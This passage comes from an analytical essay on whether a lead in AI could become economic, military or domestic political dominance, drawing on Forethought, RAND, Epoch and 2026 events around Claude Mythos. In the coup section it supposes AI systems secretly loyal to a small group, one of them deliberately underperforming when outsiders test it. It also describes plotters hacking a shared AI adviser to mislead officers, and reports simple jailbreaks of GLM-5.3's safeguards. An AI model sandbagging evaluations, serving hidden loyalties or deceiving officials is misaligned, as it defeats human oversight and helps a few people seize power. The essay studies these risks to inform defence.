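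Other governments could retaliate by taxing the leader's factories in their territory, refusing to sell it materials or attacking it. Davidson doesn't consider military intervention, and Kokotajlo assumes that nobody imposes a very strong embargo or goes to war. Members of a dominant bloc might also fear that a majority would later exclude the rest, much as Bostrom suggested about groups that seize power. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

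Even a 90% share might be temporary, since the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its dominance permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

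### Robots and factories

How soon a capability lead could become economic dominance depends mostly on how quickly machines can build more machines. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Production can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open.

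AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industries to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that scarce raw materials wouldn't be a hard barrier, though thermodynamics limits the speed of physical growth. At Binder's rate, a six-month lead would raise an American share of world output from 25% to only 32%.

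Growth might speed up later. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that reproduce without human help, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. They argue that output could eventually double every week. They also consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. A country six months behind in AI but much faster at building factories might end up with the larger economy. This fits Ding's view that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

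A single company would have to start from a much smaller base. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on frontier AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end, but if doubling took a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. In the original paper, Davidson expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, and later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening, although so much industrial capacity could quickly be turned into military power.

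## Turning a lead into military dominance

Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years on most assumptions, but armed forces could benefit from a better AI model much sooner. They already have trained staff and weapons, and for some of their work they need only a better model. A lead of four to seven months, like the American lead over China in the summer of 2026, may be long enough for an intelligence agency to exploit a new model, but it is far too short to design and build a new fleet.

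### Months for software, years for weapons

The first military uses of AI models have mostly been office work. According to CPO Magazine, the Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that Claude summarised large amounts of information for analysts and helped plan logistics. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude supported American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

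Hacking doesn't need new factories either. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

Weapons take much longer. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office found that major American weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. If AI cut that to three years, a programme would still take at least five times as long as China's lag. Simpler weapons are quicker to build, but the Pentagon has struggled to field those on time too. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline.

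| Military use | Needed besides the model | Rough conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and planning | Secure computers, trained staff | Weeks to months |
| Cyber operations | Operators, targets, legal authority | Months |
| Large numbers of drones | Factories, parts, operators | About two years or more |
| Major new weapons | Design, testing, production, trained crews | About 12 years at present |

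The times for software are guesses based on how quickly agencies have adopted recent models. All four times could shorten if AI systems took over more of the work, though a missile would still need test flights.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study in which Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the historical reasoning of Ding's book to military power and consider quick dominance through AI unlikely. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to supply them soon.

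The quick uses could still matter a lot to a country that already has strong armed forces. If hackers shut down a rival's air defences for two days, only a country with aircraft ready to attack can benefit. An AI company has no such aircraft, so it would need a government's help to turn the same ability into a military victory.

### The American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent for a decisive technological lead is the period when only the United States had atomic weapons. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first 49 months later, in August 1949. That lag was 7 to 12 times as long as China's lag in AI in the summer of 2026.

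The monopoly ended sooner than many Americans expected. In mid-1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without them the monopoly might have lasted five or six. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a country that stole an AI model could run it at once on chips it already had.

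For most of those four years, the United States had very few bombs. According to figures that its government later declassified, the stockpile grew as follows:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Specialists had to assemble the early atomic bombs by hand, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, a secret military study, the Harmon report, examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But it concluded that this alone would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

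If the stockpile grew steadily between the 1948 and 1949 figures, it reached 133 bombs in early 1949. On that estimate, the United States needed more than three and a half years to build enough bombs for a plan that its own officers didn't expect to win the war. That was almost as long as its nuclear monopoly lasted, and only about six months of the monopoly were left.

The US nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't let the United States dictate terms. In 1948, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union for years after the monopoly ended in 1949, but that didn't bring lasting dominance either.

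An AI lead could be more dangerous than the American nuclear monopoly was. A developer can run huge numbers of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, so it wouldn't face anything like the shortage of bombs that limited American war plans until 1948. AI systems can also help improve AI, whereas atomic bombs couldn't help scientists design better ones. And Bostrom pointed out that a leader would be more tempted to disarm an enemy if AI made it possible to do so without bloodshed.

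In another respect, dominance was easier to achieve in 1945 than it is now, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. By 2025, China had roughly 600 warheads and Russia had thousands.

### Claude Mythos as a test

In 2026, Anthropic had a model with exceptional hacking abilities for several months before competitors had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

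| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using Mythos internally | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected partners receive Mythos Preview | 6 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 14 |
| First week of June | The press reports use by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 14 |
| 22 June | OpenAI updates its GPT-5.5-Cyber model | 17 |
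| 14 August | China's Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 24 |

Anthropic gave the model mainly to organisations that could use it for defence. Early partners included Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The organisations that gained access in June were in more than 15 countries, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

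Epoch found that 21 organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Some of this increase may have come from spending more on looking for flaws, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos. In curl, a widely used program already checked with other AI tools, Mythos found only one minor flaw. Epoch concluded that Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting known flaws.

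When defenders fix a flaw, attackers, including American intelligence agencies, can no longer use it. By helping defenders first, Anthropic gave up some of the military value of its lead.

The US government reportedly used Mythos for attack as well. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use the model for offensive operations. The newspaper's sources said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). The NSA is also believed to have used Mythos to check its own systems. If these reports are right, a government agency began adapting the model to its needs within 14 weeks of Anthropic's first internal use, and at least 10 weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared.

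The first American competitor, OpenAI, caught up 11 weeks after Anthropic's partners received Mythos. Its updated cyber model rivalled Mythos and scored 85.6% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). But Epoch considers CyberGym too easy to separate the best models. In harder tests in May, AISI found that Mythos Preview took over one simulated network in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. GPT-5.5, before OpenAI's update, took over the first network three times.

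It is less clear when China caught up. On 24 June, the Chinese security company 360 announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos. GLM-5.3 is better evidence because outsiders have tested it. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, and Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights for two weeks while the company worked on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

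Anthropic treats GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. As a competitor, Anthropic has some interest in stressing how capable and unsafe the Chinese model is. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 only at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic's partners received Mythos. At that lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview in October or November. Depending on the estimate, China was therefore about four to seven months behind the release to partners.

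No public evidence suggests that these months changed the balance of power between the two countries. In September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to important Chinese infrastructure, but didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. By then, reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but Martin found no matching rise in cyberattacks.

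Successful spying often stays secret, so the United States may have gained more than the public knows. An agency that copied a rival's secrets would still have them after the rival built a similar model. Hidden access to a network could also outlast the lead, until someone discovered it.

A few months of better hacking with Mythos evidently didn't immediately overturn the international order, but that is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system could do. Several governments and companies also expected the advantage to be brief. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) warned that Mythos could widen differences in capability "overnight", but also that China would develop something comparable. A Lawfare commentary called keeping such models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and urged governments to focus on securing their systems.

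### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems close to giving its owner this kind of power.

They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a rival would first spy on the leading project to learn how far it had got. It could then secretly disrupt the training of new models, openly hack data centres and their power supplies, or, as a last resort, bomb them. A government that expected to lose its data centres this way would gain little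 by racing for a monopoly. The authors want governments to stabilise the stand-off by stating in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities, and agreeing to inspections.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country can currently prevent a powerful adversary from attacking a data centre with missiles, and that an attack would stop the work there almost at once. They see carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing. But they also list preventive war among AI's catastrophic risks, especially if the leading country can't convincingly promise not to use AI to dominate others.

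The proposal's most serious difficulty is deciding when to attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no particular model would clearly be the last one before dominance. A rival could start a war over a harmless model or wait until it was too late. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which lets a country wait until it is attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first because of what it thinks a competitor will soon be able to do.

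Sabotage may also achieve too little. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the leader may have copies of its models elsewhere, and its researchers still know their methods. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by two months. If the rival keeps working during the delay, it is still four months behind. It would have to attack again to catch up, and by then the leader would have better defences and a reason to retaliate. When both countries have nuclear weapons, the leader may doubt that its rival would risk attacking.

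Another RAND proposal, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller's "rideout" strategy of April 2026, aims to make it less dangerous for the United States to fall behind. In JPMorganChase's summary, the United States would prepare for attacks meant to disrupt its progress towards AGI, and limit the harm if an adversary gained an AI-enabled military advantage first. A country that could survive being several months behind would have less reason to attack the leader. But better protection for data centres would also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

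### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear second strike

To dominate China or Russia by force, the leader in AI would have to take away that country's nuclear second strike, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" first among the problems in *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Amadori and colleagues draw on that paper and on Aschenbrenner to list possible weapons, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

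Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He suggests, among other things, that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That would require an industrial explosion first, so it is one of the slow routes to military power unless factories can multiply within months.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are much more doubtful. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they consider whether AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable an enemy's command systems, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They think each effort would run into physical limits and countermeasures, such as quieter submarines and decoys.

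The attacker also has to succeed almost completely. Suppose the enemy has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive on average | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99% effectiveness, the attacker would probably face retaliation, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target without revealing its plan, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on a system that had never been tested against that target.

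The calculation assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently, but a major scientific advance might make them fail together. A new way of seeing through seawater could expose every submarine at once, and a successful attack on the command system could stop all the launchers from firing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is strongest against improvements to known technologies. It can't rule out a discovery that only a superintelligent system would make, though the leader would still have to build and install any new sensors before its rival noticed.

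AI could make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming attack possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that better intelligence about where warheads are might push nuclear powers towards launching at ambiguous signs of an attack. They cite a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, which warned that merely believing an adversary had such intelligence might be enough. They also worry that autonomous weapons could attack command centres very quickly, and that military leaders relying on AI would have less time to correct mistakes or call each other during a crisis.

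### Visible and hidden leads

Whether a rival attacks depends on what it believes about the lead. In a simple model, attacking makes sense for the rival if:

chance that the leader will dominate × chance that sabotage prevents it × loss from being dominated > cost of attacking

Suppose a rival would lose 100 points if the leader dominated it and 10 points by attempting sabotage, which has a 50% chance of working. The rival should attempt sabotage if it thinks the leader has more than a 20% chance of achieving dominance. If the leader announces a breakthrough that raises this estimate from 5% to 30%, the rival may sabotage it before it can use its advantage. If the leader keeps the breakthrough secret, the rival's estimate may stay at 5% until it is too late for sabotage to work.

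Open displays of new power have provoked strong reactions before. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned the small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. The reaction to Mythos was milder. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that 360 described the American model as a strategic capability China could not do without, and presented its own system 11 weeks after the Mythos preview. Nobody is known to have attacked Anthropic's data centres over it, as one would expect if no government thought Mythos was close to giving the United States dominance.

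A leader that hides a capability can't use it to make threats, and if it proves the capability by demonstrating a cyberattack, other countries can fix the vulnerability it used. Keeping the secret may also be hard. The press learned about Mythos from a leaked draft within five weeks of Anthropic's first internal use, and foreign intelligence agencies may find out about such projects sooner.

Rivals may also assume the worst about a project they can't see. In the example above, a government that thought secrecy implied a 25% chance of dominance should attack, even if the project was failing. Inspections could prevent that mistake, but they would also reveal a large lead if there was one. A leader therefore has more reason to refuse inspections when its lead is large, which is also when its rivals have the most to fear.

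## Turning a lead into political control at home

A nuclear-armed rival can deter the country that leads in AI, but that country's legislature, courts and citizens have no comparable protection against people who seize power from within. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

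"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, which armies or governments might then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The first two become dangerous mainly once governments and armies depend on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, and it depends most directly on a lead.

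### How a small force can win

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by a few battalions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains how such small forces can succeed, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues and want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new rulers.

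Suppose an army has ten equal units, and nine of them prefer the elected government. If each of the nine expects the others to resist, they all resist and win easily. But suppose the tenth unit captures the radio station and announces that the generals support the coup. If nobody contradicts it, each of the nine may give in because it expects to fight alone, even though it still prefers the elected government.

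AI could help plotters create those expectations. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. AI could also make it easier to govern after a coup. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A future regime might use AI to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

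Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours points out. Davidson thinks AI would first make executive coups more likely, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. Venezuela, for example, had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. A leader attempting this with much better AI than the opposition would have an advantage in every election campaign, lawsuit and negotiation.

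In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years. This is a personal judgement, since no past coup involved AI that could replace the plotters' human supporters.

### Exclusive access between projects and within one

One way a project could gain exclusive access is by pulling far ahead of all the others. Forethought thinks this could happen if fewer companies can afford each new generation of models, if automated research speeds up the leader first, or if a government merges the competing projects. Outsiders would then struggle to inspect the leader's models because they would have only weaker AI to do it with.

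Access to the most capable models could also narrow within an AI company. Today many employees can use the newest models because they need them for their research. Once AI systems do that research, the company could restrict the models to a few people on security grounds. The chief executive might still demand to use them unmonitored, and could direct more compute to their own projects. A head of state could demand similar access, citing national security.

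This second route doesn't require a lead over foreign rivals. Suppose an American and a Chinese company finish equally good models on the same day. If only five executives can use the American model, then American judges, legislators and most of the American company's own staff have to rely on weaker ones, and the Chinese company's model doesn't help them.

The executives' advantage lasts until someone who is willing and able to stop them has comparable AI. If the advantage begins on 1 January, and another American company finishes an equally good model on 1 March and offers it to Congress, the advantage lasts two months.

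The group might also be able to hide how capable its model is. A model secretly loyal to the group could deliberately do badly when outsiders tested it. SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of internal risks, but the accuracy of those summaries depends on the developers' own assessments.

### How long the advantage has to last

People who seize a government need their AI lead only until they control its institutions. After that, they can use the army, the police and the law to keep power, and can order competing developers to shut down or hand over their models.

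Suppose a group needs eight weeks to find weaknesses in military computer systems and plan a coup, one week to carry it out, and four weeks to put its own people in charge, so it needs an advantage for 13 weeks, or three months. These numbers are invented, but they are similar to the delays with Claude Mythos, which reached partners after six weeks and was still unavailable to the public after four months. Partners who received the model after six weeks would have seven weeks to resist, if they were able and willing, but opponents who had to wait for the public release would get it after the group had finished.

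Mythos was no basis for a coup, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic's staff wanted one. But the same delays would matter more once automated research sped up AI progress.

Dominating other countries takes much longer on most routes:

| Route | Rough time needed | What replaces the AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Coup using hacking and deception | Weeks to months | Control of the army, police and government |
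| Secretly building a robot army | Months with automated factories, years without | The group's own armed force |
| Removing checks from within the government | Years | Control of courts, elections and agencies |
| Outgrowing the rest of the world | A 19-month head start to reach half of world output, if the leader's output doubles yearly | A larger economy |
| Building major new weapons | About 12 years at present | A stronger military |

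The times for the first three routes are guesses. A coup looks fast partly because the plotters take over an existing army and state, while a country that wants to dominate others may have to build new factories and weapons. The months of sole control that the AI Futures Project imagines in *AI 2040* could therefore be enough to take over one country but not to conquer a rival.

A quick coup could fail even after seeming to succeed. If the new rulers depended on engineers, power station workers and tax officials who refused to work for them, four weeks wouldn't be nearly enough to secure control. The three-month estimate assumes that AI could replace these people or that most of them would go along with the coup.

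### Losing checks without a coup

Hadshar also worries about a slower process in which nobody overthrows the government. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she describes a future United States that still holds elections. Parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever promises the largest state payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

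In this scenario, citizens lose their influence because nobody needs their work. A strike has no effect if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its taxpayers. Hadshar compares this to oil-rich autocracies. Judges and journalists are also supposed to limit what powerful people can do, but they might come to rely on the same companies' AI to keep up with events.

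Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would never give it up. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep it, but worried that voting would stop affecting the most important decisions.

The size of a developer's lead matters less when power is gained gradually than in a coup. Several companies with equally good models could gain power together, as long as they owned most of the chips. A single company that wanted all the power would have to keep its lead for years, and competitors and open models would have time to catch up. Opponents would also have several elections to respond. But a gradual loss of influence is harder to recognise than a coup, and no single event would make it clear that it was time to act.

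Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now. Hadshar considers this the strongest objection to her view. She replies that changes may come too quickly for institutions to respond, that wars or unemployment may distract people, and that many of today's elite may grow so rich that they stop objecting. Resistance could fail for these reasons, but they don't show that it would.

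### Suppliers, rivals and orders from the state

A company's leaders would find it hard to overpower the state because they depend on it. The company's data centres need electricity and permits, its chips cross borders, and it relies on courts to enforce its contracts. Other companies also own much of its compute and could cut off access, and without chips even a model that can run a million copies of itself is of little use.

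But governments may also come to depend on the company. If one developer supplied most of the AI in the army and civil service, officials could not switch it off without disabling their own institutions. Forethought therefore wants armies to buy AI systems from several independent developers.

Competing developers could also stop a coup. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be three weeks apart in September 2026. With a gap that size, if a group in the leading company needed 13 weeks to seize power, its rival would have equally good AI for the last 10. The rival could help the government look for hacked systems or hidden loyalties, but it would have to suspect something was wrong and decide to help.

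A small capability gap between companies offers much less protection against a head of state. If the president can demand access to every company's best model while Congress has to wait for the public versions, it makes little difference whether the companies are three weeks or a year apart.

### The June 2026 withdrawal order

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could overrule a leading developer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind the order. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed, but it disabled both models for every customer because it concluded that it could not comply any other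 way.

Anthropic had released the models just days earlier, and Fable 5 had the highest score of any public model on Epoch's index. Having the best public model evidently gave the company no way to refuse. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) adds that Fable 5 became widely available again, but only American organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5.

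This is good evidence that the state held power over the company in 2026. It is weaker evidence that a state would hold power over a company whose AI could hack government systems or direct an army of robots. The government also had to know there was a problem before it could act. Its concern began when researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which they could do because Fable 5 was public. Outside researchers could not have tested a model that only a few executives could use.

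The order also left a gap in access between insiders and the public. It applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could still legally use the models during the almost three weeks when ordinary Americans had no access.

### When the government decides who gets access

A government can also abuse its power to block a company's model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government wasn't seriously worried about Fable 5 and was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit the military use of Claude. The government gave security reasons, and Amazon's report provides some support for them. Whatever the motive, a government that can block a dangerous model with an unexplained letter could use the same power against a company that criticizes it.

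Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains that the NSA uses a classified process to decide which models the system covers. Developers are expected to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive them. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a deadline for public access, so the government and a few companies could in principle keep a model to themselves indefinitely. Officials and leading developers would then gain power together, a possibility that is easy to miss when comparing the state's power with the companies'.

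Thirty days would be too short for the 13-week coup described above, but a secret extension could make it long enough. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also notes that the White House chief of staff has a specific role in deciding which models the system covers, so someone very close to the president holds some of this power.

OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the limited release began on 26 June and that the government approved a broad one by 8 July. It describes how a president could abuse this power, for example by having the government secretly count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The think tank accepts that a president may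 sometimes need to block a model, but it wants the government to disclose every such decision and wants courts and Congress to be able to reverse it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government still hadn't published the rules of its review system.

### Sharing access, and what it costs

If a group needs 13 weeks of exclusive access, its opponents don't need to prevent it from getting the best model first. They only need comparable access early enough to detect the plan and respond. Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different capabilities:

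| Capability | Who should have access or oversight | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise all political parties, auditors and employees | Some people will use it to manipulate others |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and outside auditors | More people could leak the company's methods |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, then others | A defender could secretly exploit flaws instead of fixing them |
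| Weapons research | Several government bodies should oversee it, without wide sharing | Oversight slows the work, and secrets may spread |

Sharing access with many organisations makes leaks more likely. If each one had a 1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, independently of the others, ten of them would have almost a 10% chance of at least one leak. This is a practical problem. In April 2026, a group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos. Developers can reduce the risk by letting outsiders use a model without giving them its weights, but they would still lose some of their lead if rivals could learn from the model's answers.

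It also matters which part of the government gets access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that gave NIST, a federal standards agency, pre-release access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST could help the government notice a dangerous company, but it belongs to the executive branch, so it offers little protection against a president. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have frontier AI as well.

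Even then, equal access to a model wouldn't mean equal power. If a president's staff could run a million copies and a congressional committee only a thousand, the president would have far more AI labour. Congress would need its own supply of compute, which would be expensive.

Outside evaluators could watch how a company's leaders use their models. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give them the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. If the company's investors paid them well, they would have a reason to please those investors, and if they earned much less than the staff around them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf also points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. A company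 could end a voluntary arrangement just when its leaders had something to hide.

Merging the leading projects under government control might improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but Forethought opposes it unless other risks make it necessary. With only one project, nobody outside it would have equally good AI to inspect its models. Hadshar is also wary of putting all development into a single international institution. She prefers an international body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, that hires several competing developers.

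Forethought hopes that even powerful people will support such limits now, because none of them can be sure who will be able to seize power. That reason gets weaker once one developer or government is clearly ahead, because its leaders then know the limits would mostly apply to them.
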